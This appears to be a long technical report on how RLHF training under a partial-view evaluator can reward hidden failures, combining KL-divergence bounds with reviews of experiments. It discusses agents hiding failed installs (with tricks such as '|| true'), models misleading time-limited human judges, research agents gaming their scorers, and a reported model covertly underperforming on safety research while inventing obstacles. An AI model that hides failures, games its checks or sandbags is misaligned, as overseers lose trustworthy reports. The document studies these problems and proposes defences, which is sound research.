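Published KL values are often well above the few nats at which these limits are useful. Wang and colleagues trained a small chat model with nine methods, all without a KL penalty, and judged quality with a second reward model kept out of training. Quality peaked at a KL between 27 and 45 nats per answer. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports a KL of 9.2 with a penalty and 192.6 without one for a model trained to write summaries. If these are totals per summary, as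 their size suggests, we can calculate how rare a behaviour could be before training and still become universal within each run's KL. PPO and GRPO in the table are common reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Training run | KL (nats) | Rarest behaviour that could become universal |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, PPO with KL penalty | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Wang and colleagues, PPO at peak quality | 27.2 | 1 in 700 billion |
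| Wang and colleagues, GRPO at peak quality | 38.8 | 1 in 70 quadrillion |

These are worst cases. Long answers can differ in many harmless ways, and changes in wording, length and format probably account for most of the KL in these runs. But we can't tell from the total how much of it comes from any particular behaviour.

A policy with a high KL can also perform well. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model to give lower scores to answers that it might be overrating, then trained a policy against it with no penalty. That policy had a KL of 114.0, and a judge model rated its summaries above human ones 40.8% of the time. The penalized policy at 9.2 nats scored about the same, at 40.2%, while the policy at 192.6 nats, which was trained on the ordinary reward model, scored 7.2%. A limit of 4.6 nats, the highest that still prevents an agent from always hiding at a base rate of 1%, would have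 excluded all three policies, including the two that performed well.

### The base rate is hidden too

Every limit so far depends on the base rate of hidden failures, which can't be determined from the evaluator's labels. The share of silent logs is an upper bound on that rate, since a hidden failure always leaves a silent log. If 10% of the reference policy's logs are silent, at most 10% of its runs are hidden failures. But at a base rate of 10%, a KL divergence of only 2.3 nats would be enough to make every run a hidden failure.

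The relevant base rate also covers every way of misleading the evaluator, including ways nobody has thought of. If there are a thousand such ways, each with a probability of one in a million, and no two occur in the same run, the reference policy misleads the evaluator in 0.1% of runs. The trained policy can then mislead the evaluator in every run with a divergence of 6.9 nats, half of what a developer would calculate by considering only one of those ways.

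RLHF normally averages KL over prompts, so a policy can also diverge sharply on a few of them and stay within the limit. Suppose an agent hides in 1% of runs on every kind of task, and training changes its behaviour only on the hardest 1% of tasks, where it now always hides. The average KL is 0.01 × 4.6 = 0.046 nats. Overall, hiding has risen only from 1% to about 2%, as the inequality requires, but the rise is concentrated on the tasks where an agent is most likely to have a failure it could hide.

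### Where to measure the divergence

By the data-processing inequality, KL measured on logs is at most KL measured on complete runs, so a limit on complete runs also limits the logs, but a limit on logs can miss changes that the logs don't show. Consider a computer on which CUDA can't be installed. The reference policy shows an error in 90% of runs, stops early in 9% and hides a failure in 1%, and the last two outcomes both leave a silent log. A trained policy that always hides the failure has a KL of ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats on complete runs. On logs, silence rises from 10% to 100%, which gives a KL of only ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. The other 2.3 nats come from the rise in the share of silent logs that hide a failure, from 10% to 100%.

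KL divergence measured on logs can be zero even when the agent's behavior has changed. Suppose the agent still shows an error in 90% of runs but replaces all early stops with hidden failures. The KL is zero on the logs but 0.23 on the complete runs, and hidden failures are ten times as common as before.

Standard RLHF avoids this mistake when it calculates KL divergence from the probabilities of everything the model writes, including its commands. A KL penalty that covered only the agent's final message would repeat the mistake.

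Even when a penalty covers every command, its effect depends on whether the developer sums or averages the KL over steps. By the chain rule, the KL between complete runs equals the expected sum of the KLs at each step, with the expectation taken over the situations the trained policy reaches. The computer's responses add nothing to this sum, because the computer responds to a given command in the same way under both policies. A limit on the sum therefore limits the probability of every event in the run.

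This seems to conflict with Laidlaw and colleagues' proof that penalties on action probabilities can't guarantee an improvement in true reward. In their counterexample, the agent can move from one state to another that the proxy overrates, and it can't return. At each step, the reference policy makes this move with a small probability ε, and another policy makes it with probability 2ε. As the runs get longer, ε shrinks in proportion. In the limit, the reference policy spends half its time in the overrated state, while the other policy spends two thirds. Yet the KL divergence between them at each step is only about 0.39ε, which shrinks towards zero.

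An agent that starts in the first state stays there for 1/(2ε) steps on average, so the total KL is about 0.19 nats, however small ε is. The penalty in the theorem includes a factor that turns this total into an average per step, so the penalty gets weaker as runs get longer. The theorem and the chain rule are therefore consistent. Mroueh notes that the data-processing inequality also holds for random summaries. One such summary picks a step at random and records only its state and action. A limit on the total KL therefore also limits how much the distribution of that state and action can change.

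For example, an average of 0.005 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a run in which the agent writes 1,000 tokens. That is enough to raise the frequency of a behaviour from 1% of runs to all of them.

One of Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments closely resembles the problem of a misleading view. A simulated robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy gives it extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs.

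| Training method | True reward |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward with no penalty | 2.35 |
| Proxy reward with KL penalty on actions | 6.33 |
| Proxy reward with chi-squared penalty on states and actions | 9.17 |
| True reward | 8.54 |

A divergence penalty overcame a reward for false appearances here, and it worked much better when applied to states and actions together than to actions alone. However, the table reports each method's result at the best of several penalty strengths, and choosing the best one required knowing the true reward, which a developer who could see only whether the tomatoes looked watered would not have known.

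### When the reference policy is a poor guide

*When to use quantilization* gives a guarantee that holds only if the reward function accounts for the failures that are common in the reference behaviour, though it may leave out others. Labels based on logs can violate this condition because they miss hidden failures, however common those are. If the reference policy already hides failures in 20% of runs, a policy that always hides them needs to diverge from it by only ln 5 ≈ 1.6 nats.

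The reference policy can acquire such habits from earlier training. Suppose a developer trains the CUDA agent in four rounds with β = 1, using each round's result as the reference policy for the next. Each round multiplies the odds of hiding by e^1.75, so the rate rises from 1% to 5.5%, 25%, 66% and 92%. The KL from each round's own reference policy never exceeds 0.37 nats, but the final policy's KL from the original is 3.94 nats. A single round with β = 0.25 would have produced the same policy.

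Cohen and colleagues describe a problem that arises even when the reference policy imitates people who never misbehave. Suppose these people never hide failures, but a model trained to imitate them does so with probability 1%. The KL from the people to the model is only 0.01, so the imitation looks excellent. An agent trained from this model with β = 1 hides failures 5.5% of the time, at a KL of 0.05 from the model. Its KL from the people is infinite because it does something they never do.

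The problem is worst in new situations. Cohen and colleagues study an idealized imitator that predicts people's behaviour by taking a weighted average of the predictions of every possible computer program. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Every program that imitates people well has a variant that behaves identically until some event happens for the first time and then acts to get a high score, so no data from before the event can rule the variant out.

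If the variant needs Δ more bits, the imitator must assign score-seeking behaviour after the event a probability of at least 2^(−Δ). An agent can therefore adopt this behaviour with a total divergence from the imitator of at most Δ × ln 2 nats, however long it continues. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this raises the required divergence extremely slowly. A base rate of score-seeking estimated on familiar tasks may therefore be much too low for unfamiliar ones.

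Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student, and another, trained by reinforcement learning, played a teacher whose reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. Each conversation had a hard KL limit of 10 or 20 nats. The teacher learned to say nothing, because a silent student earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the teacher's first few empty replies. After those, the original model gave further silence a high probability, so continuing to say nothing added almost no divergence.

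A limit of 10 nats allows behaviour with a base rate of 1 in 22,000 to become universal. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the imitator overestimated how often real teachers do this. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the untrained teacher above the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and above the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. The experiment shows that training can exploit a gap between the imitator and the people it imitates within a fairly tight KL limit. It does not involve a partial view, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not confirm the whole theory.

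The proposed remedy is a more cautious reference policy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible explanation of people's behaviour assigns to it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent uses the remainder to ask for help. If the correct explanation is among the plausible ones, any policy within a given KL divergence of this reference is also within that divergence of people's actual policy. Nobody yet knows how to compute this reference policy efficiently. It would also inherit any hiding that people do.

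### Two worlds with the same labels

Even if the reference policy is sound and the developer measures KL correctly on complete runs, the KL and the labels together don't determine whether training has done harm. We can show this with the ambiguity that Lang and colleagues found in the CUDA task.

In world A, stopping early is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth −14. In world B, stopping early is worth −1 and a hidden failure is worth 4. As explained earlier, an evaluator who is 10% suspicious of every silent log gives the same labels with the same probabilities in both worlds. Training with a given β therefore produces the same policy in both, at the same KL.

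| | True return of reference policy | True return after training (β = 0.25) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 3.45 | −1.09 | −4.54 |
| World B | 3.54 | 7.17 | +3.63 |

Any formula that uses only the labels, the two policies and the divergence between them gives the same result in both of these worlds. Such a formula also cannot bound the loss. In a third world with the same labels, stopping is worth 21 and a hidden failure is worth −194. Training with β = 1 would lower the true return there by 4.3, even though the KL divergence is only 0.05. More extreme values would make the loss arbitrarily large without changing the labels.

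Limiting the range of possible returns rules out such extremes, but it gives only the earlier Pinsker-type bound, under which the loss is at most the range times √(KL/2). If returns lie between −14 and 11, the bound permits a loss of 3.9 at a KL of 0.05, while the actual loss in world A is 0.22. At a KL of 0.60, it permits 13.7, while the actual loss is 1.20. The reference policy's return is 3.45, so the loss can never exceed 17.45, and above about 1 nat the bound is too loose to rule out any possible loss.

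### What a developer would need to know

Lang and colleagues' theorems contain no divergence penalty, and the divergence bounds from earlier do not model an evaluator with a partial view. But we can combine the two. Since apparent return equals true return plus observation error, training can lower the true return only if observation error grows by more than the apparent return does. A divergence limit can restrict this growth if the developer knows four things:

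1. The base rate b of runs that the evaluator overestimates for any reason, on the same mix of tasks as in training.
2. The divergence from that same reference policy, over everything the trained policy does in a complete run. Together with b, this gives the highest possible rate p of overestimated runs.
3. The largest amount M by which the evaluator can overestimate a run.
4. The average amount U by which the evaluator underestimates the reference policy's runs.

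It then follows that

true gain ≥ apparent gain − p × M − U

The third term is there because a policy can also raise its apparent return by correcting an underestimate, as happens in overjustification.

In the CUDA task, M is 13.5, and U is zero if the reference policy never stops early. If the evaluator overestimates one run in a million and the KL is 1 nat, p is at most 9.5%, and an apparent gain above 1.3 guarantees that the true return has risen. With a base rate of 1%, the apparent gain would have to exceed 4.8, far more than hiding or normal logging could provide. If the developer held chi-squared to 1 at a base rate of one in a million, p would be at most 0.1%, and an apparent gain of 0.014 would be enough.

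If the base rate were exactly zero, any finite KL would exclude manipulation, but language models almost never give a possible behaviour zero probability. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound replaces b, M and U with one quantity, the correlation between proxy and true return, but measuring that correlation also requires true returns. The developer can estimate the divergence from the two policies' probabilities. The other three quantities depend on what happened in the reference policy's runs, which the log alone is not enough to establish.

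## How to test whether hidden outcomes are distorting the score

A bound that covers hidden failures depends on quantities that can't be estimated from the evaluator's labels, such as how often the reference policy already hides a failure. Estimating them requires finding out what actually happened in a sample of runs and comparing it with what evaluators believed. Many experiments on overoptimization can't provide these estimates because their measure of true quality uses the same text as the proxy.

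### A larger reward model as the truth

The overoptimization curves described earlier come from an experiment in which Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its scores, then used the large model to measure the "true" quality of policies optimized against the smaller ones.

The large model and the small ones all read only a prompt and an answer. If an agent's closing message falsely claimed that CUDA was working, the large model would have no better way to check than a small one. Apparent and true return are equal in this design, so observation error is zero, and any gap between the large model's score and a small model's score is reward-model error.

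Laidlaw and colleagues used a similar design for their chatbot experiment, with a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter "true" reward model. Training without a penalty lowered the true score from 16.37 to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. They did not train a policy directly on the larger model's scores, because they found that enough optimization could exploit that model too. They also used a third model to compare the policies' answers with those of the reference policy. The KL-penalized policy's answers won about half of these comparisons in the median run, but only 12% in the worst of five runs. These results are evidence about reward-model error, since all three models read the same answers.

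To reveal observation error, an experiment needs an evaluator with a restricted view and a measure of the outcome that does not depend on that view. Lang and colleagues' terminal simulations have both, but the researchers chose the evaluator's beliefs themselves.

### A sprinkler that makes tomatoes look watered

In the tomato-watering task from the previous section, the proxy corresponds to the judgement of someone who sees only whether the plants look watered, and the simulator separately records how many really are. Nobody trains a reward model, so the whole gap between proxy and true reward is observation error.

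At its best strength, the chi-squared penalty on states and actions raised the true reward from the reference policy's 5.86 to 9.17. The results Laidlaw and colleagues report for other strengths vary widely.

| Weight of the chi-squared penalty | Median true reward over five runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.35 |
| 0.0005 | 0.53 |
| 0.001 | 0.60 |
| 0.0025 | 9.04 |
| 0.005 | 9.16 |
| 0.01 | 9.17 |
| 0.025 | 8.61 |
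| 0.05 | 7.99 |

A penalty that was too weak did worse than no penalty. The true reward rose fifteenfold between weights of 0.001 and 0.0025, similar to the sharp threshold we calculated for the KL penalty in the CUDA task. The five runs still varied widely at 0.0025, so the penalty worked reliably only at 0.005 and above.

The recommended weight, from the theorem behind this penalty, is σ_proxy × √(1 − r²), where σ_proxy is 0.05 in this task. A correlation r of 0.995 gives a weight of 0.005, and lower correlations give larger weights. If the true correlation is 0.995 or less, a developer who knew it would therefore have chosen a weight that works. A developer who estimated r from how the tomatoes look would have found a perfect correlation and used no penalty.

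The reference policy also made the problem easier. Laidlaw and colleagues trained it on the true reward, then had it take a random action 10% of the time to leave room for improvement. It was already good at watering tomatoes, and it probably rarely stood in the sprinkler, which is at the end of a narrow hallway where occasional random steps would seldom take the robot. The experiment is good evidence that a divergence limit can overcome false appearances when the reference policy is sound. But a developer who could see only how the tomatoes look could not have trained the reference policy on the true reward.

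### Human evaluators with little time

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In this report's terms, correctness is the true return, the evaluators' approval is the apparent return, and the training score is the proxy reward.

One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a story and argue for the choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the story, but stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes about 15 minutes to read. The other task was to write a program. Evaluators had ten minutes to check it, using tests they wrote themselves. The correct answers to the story questions came from people with no time limit, and the programs had to pass an average of 34 prepared tests.

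The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model built for this task and once with a general one built from chatbot users' preferences. They then used 250 questions to compare each policy before and after training, without telling the 35 readers and 10 programmers which version they were judging. Correctness barely changed. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, measured on questions that both versions got wrong.

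| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

We can separate overestimation from underestimation by counting an approval as 1 and a rejection as 0. The error rate is then average overestimation plus average underestimation, and the approval rate minus the correctness rate is average overestimation minus average underestimation. In the programming task, the error rate and approval rate both rose by about 14 points. If correctness stayed the same, nearly all of the additional errors were wrong programs that evaluators accepted, which is deceptive inflation. With the task-specific reward model, the error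 rate rose by 15.6 points but the approval rate by only 6.0. Under the same assumption, overestimation rose by 10.8 points and underestimation by 4.8, so evaluators also rejected more correct answers.

The programming results suggest how this happened. A pilot study had found that evaluators mostly relied on two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest prepared tests. After training, the model wrote wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators tried. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the prepared tests, while the program it wrote before training passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, which made evaluators depend even more on their own tests.

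Training on actual correctness, by contrast, improved correctness and raised the false-positive rate much less than training on the proxies did. The increase in evaluators' errors therefore seems to come from the training score rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

Of the studies with real evaluators, this one gives the most direct evidence of observation error, but the time limit was the same throughout, so we can't tell how many of the errors evaluators would have avoided with an hour. The payments also discouraged them from answering "unsure", and Wen and colleagues warn against treating the stated confidence levels as true probabilities.

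### A dispute about what the scorer could see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a serious problem in the code for the question-answering task. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. The policy received only the beginning of the story, which in 86–88% of cases was not enough to determine the right answer. It therefore usually had to guess, and the reward models had no story to check its answer against. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the policy chose the same letter in about 98% of its answers.

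They then gave the full story to both the policy and the general reward model, switched to a newer language model, and let it reason in writing before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it ended at about 50%. When they kept the newer model but withheld the story again, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the proxy reward rose.

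The original researchers told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check long documents either. Chandna and colleagues reply that the paper does not mention this and that a developer would normally try to avoid such a limit. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

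The human evaluations weren't repeated and the programming model wasn't retrained, so those results remain less contested. The programming task is also open to doubt because the experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged the dense programs that evaluators found hard to read.

For deciding whether a bound applies, the realism of the setup matters less than whether the experiment isolates the effect of the evaluator's partial view. A reward model that never receives the story has an extremely partial view, and it can reward an argument for being persuasive but not for being correct. But the policy didn't have the story either, and a policy that can't work out the right answer has little to gain from trying, whatever its evaluator can see. Chandna and colleagues restored the story to both at once, so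 their results don't show how much of the improvement came from a better-informed reward model. Their rerun also has no human ratings, so it can't separate observation error from reward-model error.

### Research agents that produce their own evidence

In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 17 language models on 38 tasks. The instructions in their first experiment asked each agent to reach a pass mark and neither allowed nor forbade gaming the scorer. Each task had one scorer that the agent could read and sometimes edit, and a second, isolated scorer that checked the work on data the agent could not reach. To decide whether an agent had exploited the scoring, an evaluator examined the full record of the run, together with automatic checks for actions such as reading the test answers.

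Agents exploited the scoring in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks, where a claim may leave little evidence in the code. On narrower tasks, such as speeding up an encryption routine, the rate was 2.9%.

These rates mix the two kinds of error. In one open-ended task, the agent designs and runs its own evaluation of a given model, and the visible scorer accepts whatever result the agent reports. An agent can therefore report nearly 1.0 for a model that scores about 0.5 in an independent evaluation, and every agent that ran this task exploited the weakness. This is observation error, because the scorer receives only the reported result. In another task, the agent summarizes documents, and the visible scorer measures how much of a reference text the summary covers, with no penalty for length or repetition. The scorer receives the whole summary, where any reader would notice the padding,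 so this is closer to reward-model error, although the score is a fixed formula and not a trained model.

The tenfold difference also does not isolate the effect of missing evidence, because the tasks differ in other ways. For example, several of the open-ended tasks leave the test answers in a file the agent can read.

The experiment involved no training, so its results can serve as rough base rates. If the reference policy exploits the scoring in 30.5% of runs, a KL divergence of 1.2 nats is enough for the trained policy to do so in every run. At 2.9%, it would take 3.5 nats. The rates are averages over many models and tasks, so neither divergence figure applies to a particular training run.

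Huang, Xu and colleagues also looked for the point in a run where the agent first showed signs of exploiting the scoring. In the 51 runs where they could identify it, the median was 71% of the way through. A developer who samples only the early part of long runs to estimate how often this happens would miss most such behaviour.

### Work that quietly falls short

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, about its model GPT-6 Astra. When staff used the model for safety research, they had noticed that it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that in most of these sessions its monitors did not flag this behavior as misalignment.

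OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with pairs of coding tasks, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. Both tasks in a pair had the same technical content, but the names, comments and documentation presented one as safety research and the other as work on AI capabilities. OpenAI used a hidden list of criteria to measure how much the model had actually done. Astra met 10% of the criteria on the safety version and 16% on the capabilities version, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

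Open refusals explained little of the gap, since excluding them still left 5 points. The gap shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI excluded every run whose written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. The model had therefore often done less work without recording a decision to do so, and someone checking its reasoning for such a decision would have missed the reduced effort.

The hidden criteria measure the outcome independently, but the test does not include ratings of the same runs by people who saw only what a user would see. An invented obstacle probably makes unfinished work look more reasonable than it is, but we don't know by how much. The matched tasks therefore show a loss of true return without measuring either kind of error.

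OpenAI found that the gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. In some tests, one of the graders used in that training rated covert underperformance higher than either refusing openly or doing the full task. This would be observation error if the grader could not see that work was missing, and reward-model error if it could see this but misjudged it. According to IT之家, OpenAI has not established that this grader caused the behaviour, and found no evidence that the model was strategically obstructing safety research.

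A researcher could also teach a model that its grader and its users want different things, then test which of them it favors at different stages of training. If later versions favored the grader more often, that would not show either kind of error, because the test measures the model's aims and not the accuracy of a score. However, a model that aims to please its grader would have a reason to exploit both kinds of error.

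### A minimal test

None of these experiments changes what evaluators can see while keeping everything else the same. For the CUDA task, a developer could do this in five steps:

1. Freeze the reference policy and the trained policy, and save complete runs of both on the same set of tasks.
2. Give each run to two evaluators who don't know which policy produced it. One sees only the log and works under the same conditions as the people who labelled the training data. The other also sees every command and the final state of the machine.
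3. Ask both evaluators how much the run is worth on the same scale, and pay them by a rule that makes an honest estimate their best choice.
4. Measure the outcome separately, for example by running a small CUDA program on the saved machine once the agent has no more access to it.
5. Score each run with the reward model, using the same input as in training.

For each policy, the reward-model error is the average proxy reward minus the average logged estimate. The observation error is the average logged estimate minus the measured outcome. The evaluators with full access show how much of the observation error comes from the restricted view.

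The table shows what the test would find in three situations. Each number is the change from the reference policy to the trained policy. The first row uses the earlier four-outcome test case, where training raised the rate of hidden failures from 1% to 35%. The other two rows have the same rise in proxy reward and fall in true return, but for different reasons.

| Problem | Proxy reward | Evaluators with the log | Evaluators with full access | Measured outcome |
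|---|---|---|---|---|
| The log hides failures | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| The reward model mispredicts evaluators | +0.12 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Evaluators can't judge even the full record | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.05 |

The third row is also observation error, but more access would not reduce it. One such case is Lang and Forré's example of a mathematical proof that the evaluator can read but not check.

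This test shows whether the score is wrong about an existing policy. To find out whether the restricted view made training go wrong, the developer would have to train two policies from the same reference policy, one on labels from each group of evaluators, and compare the measured outcomes. Both policies must have the same information, a condition missing from the dispute over the story questions.

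The number of runs required depends on what the developer wants to know. In the test case, the evaluators with the log overestimate the trained policy by 0.175 on average. If their estimates are as consistent as in the example, 50 runs would measure this overestimate with a standard error of about 0.03. Detecting the fall in true return directly takes many more runs because outcomes vary so much from run to run. The developer would need about 1,200 runs of each policy for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.05.

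Measuring the base rate of hidden failures is even harder. If the reference policy hides a failure in 1% of runs, a sample of 50 runs has a 61% chance of containing none. Finding none in 300 runs would show only that the rate is below 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a hidden failure, each with an independent check of what happened.

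## How to change training or evaluation so that a bound applies

A limit on divergence from the reference policy covers hidden failures only if the developer knows how often that policy already misleads the evaluator, and a guarantee about learning from preferences covers them only if the labels reflect what happened. Besides modelling the evaluator's beliefs, a developer has six ways to meet these conditions, and can combine them.

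| Repair | What it supplies | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit complete runs | The base rate, or the trained policy's own rate of hiding | Hundreds of careful checks | The audit misses one kind of failure |
| Mix a few well-informed labels with many cheap ones | Labels that partly reflect outcomes | Expert time | The cheap labels outvote the good ones |
| Collect feedback after consequences appear | Labels closer to the true return | Delay, or a simulator | The harm doesn't show in the consequences |
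| Limit the policy's influence on later observations and rewards | A weaker incentive to manipulate | Lower performance | The manipulation takes a single step |
| Optimize for the worst plausible true reward | Protection against a range of errors | Excessive caution | The assumed range is too narrow |
| Ask the model what happened | The facts missing from the log | Checking its answers | The model gives the answer that looks right |

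### Auditing complete runs

An audit examines the commands and the final state of the machine in a random sample of runs to establish what happened. If none of n runs contains a hidden failure, the base rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. 300 clean runs therefore give the 1% limit mentioned earlier, and 3,000 give 0.1%. A policy that produces a hidden failure in every run would then need a KL divergence of at least 4.6 nats under the 1% limit, or 6.9 nats under the 0.1% limit.

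Ten times as many audits thus add only 2.3 nats. With a KL limit of 1 nat, this increase lowers the highest possible rate of hiding from 36% to 22%. With a chi-squared limit of 1, it lowers that maximum from 11% to 3.3%, so extra audits help more when the developer limits chi-squared.

A developer can do fewer audits by concentrating on suspicious runs. In the earlier test case, 21% of the reference policy's runs leave a silent log. If every hidden failure leaves a silent log, 63 clean audits of a random sample of those runs support the same 1% limit as 300 clean audits of a random sample of all runs. The saving depends on that assumption, because the smaller audit would miss any failure that leaves a false confirmation.

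Auditing the trained policy is more direct than relying on a KL limit. Suppose the developer wants to be sure that the trained policy hides failures in at most 1% of runs. Three hundred audited runs with no hidden failures are enough. A KL limit of 1 nat would guarantee the same thing only if the base policy hid failures at a rate below about 10⁻⁴⁶, which no audit could show.

In the CUDA task with the larger payoffs, the evaluator overestimates a hidden failure by 13.5. If hidden failures are the only overestimated runs and make up at most 1% of runs, they inflate the trained policy's apparent return by at most 0.135. Comparing average measured outcomes would be much less precise. If both policies use normal logging and succeed half the time, the comparison would have a standard error of about 0.6 after 300 runs of each.

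However, such an audit covers only one frozen policy, while a base rate covers every policy within the divergence limit, including those not yet trained. Repeated testing also weakens the result. A policy that hides failures in 1% of runs passes a 300-run audit about 5% of the time, so if a developer tests 20 such policies, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes.

All these figures assume that the audit finds every hidden failure in the sample. If it misses half of them at random, finding zero in 300 shows only that the rate is below 2%. If it always misses one kind of failure, no number of audits can bound the rate of that kind. The bound therefore still depends on the full observability premise, applied to the auditor instead of the evaluator.

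Systematic misses are especially harmful if audit results feed back into training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) penalized a model whenever a monitor flagged its answer. Simulated monitors with random errors matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. A policy can learn to exploit a monitor's errors when they follow a pattern, which random errors do not.

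### Mixing costly and cheap labels

Auditing every training run would usually be too expensive. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few labels from evaluators who see the whole outcome with many from evaluators who see only part of it.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured this trade-off on yes-or-no language tasks. They trained a model first on cheap labels from a smaller model, then on correct labels. They priced a cheap label at a tenth of a correct one. The table gives the best mix at each budget, where one unit buys one correct label.

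| Budget | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 100% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% |

Cheap labels were the best purchase at small budgets, a mixture at intermediate budgets, and correct labels at large budgets. At a budget of 257, cheap labels made up 90% of the labels bought but slightly less than half of the spending.

These proportions don't apply directly to hidden failures. The small model's mistakes did not depend on what the larger model did, but an agent can learn to produce the runs that a log reader misjudges, and the log reader's labels then become less accurate as training proceeds.

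How the developer combines the labels also matters. In the CUDA task, an evaluator with the log prefers a hidden failure to a visible one 97% of the time, and one with full access almost never does. If 10% of the comparisons come from evaluators with full access and the developer pools all the labels, the hidden failure is still preferred 87% of the time. The pooled labels would favour visible failures only if about half of them came from evaluators with full access. The developer could instead train on the cheap labels first and the better ones second, as Mallen and Belrose did, so that the second stage can correct errors learned in the first.

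The reward model needs to read the commands as well, because even perfect labels would be wasted on one that reads only the log.

Which runs get the costly labels also matters. Mallen and Belrose used them on the examples the partly trained model was least certain about, which raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of 257. This could backfire for hidden failures, because a model trained on log-based labels may confidently rate a run with a silent log above one with a logged error. A random sample plus extra runs with silent logs is safer.

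A developer needs fewer costly labels to estimate a policy's average true return if the labels are used to measure the observation error instead of the whole return. In the test case, the standard deviation across runs is 0.48 for the trained policy's true return and 0.24 for its observation error. If many cheap ratings have already established the average apparent return, a quarter as many costly labels give the same precision.

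### Waiting for the consequences

Sometimes the evaluator can see more of the outcome by waiting. For example, a user who discovers that CUDA doesn't work no longer has to guess from the log whether it does. Feedback given after such a discovery is called hindsight feedback, and it brings the apparent return closer to the true one.

*RLHS* tests this with a shopping assistant. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to rely on the assistant to learn which products have it. Buying a product without the feature scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0. If the customer buys a product with the feature, the score is the lowest price of any such product divided by the price paid.

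One version of the assistant learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other learned from ratings given after a language model had simulated the customer's decision and its result. Another language model played the customer during training, but 200 people then tried the finished assistants.

| Average result | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
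| Rating after learning the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of customers who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Ratings given straight after the conversation barely differ, so they would not have shown which assistant was better.

Hindsight feedback can use simulated results if the simulation does not depend on what the assistant said. The simulator may be wrong about televisions, but the assistant can't increase its reward by making those errors worse. In the CUDA example, the simulator would have to start from the actual state of the machine, because a simulator given only the log would reproduce the evaluator's guess.

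The consequences must also include whatever makes the behaviour bad. For example, a small CUDA program fails both after an early stop, which is worth 1, and after a hidden failure, which is worth −14, so a rater who knows only that the program failed can't tell the two apart. *RLHS* also warns that when the chain of cause and effect is long, a simple simulation may miss how an early choice leads to a later result.

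### Limiting what the policy can influence

A different approach is to reduce what the policy gains from misleading evaluators, who can still make mistakes. For the CUDA agent, the developer could record each command's exit status, a number that normally shows whether the command succeeded. Discarding error messages with `2>/dev/null` doesn't change this number. An agent could still hide a failure by adding `|| true`, which changes the exit status to the one for success, so the record should include the commands too.

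*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) changes the training objective instead. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it leads to high rewards at any later point in the run. MONA counts only the reward for the current step plus an approval score, which is an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be. The overseer predicts this without seeing what the action led to.

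They prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. An agent trained with their method has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval, so it gains nothing by preparing a deception that would be rewarded several steps later.

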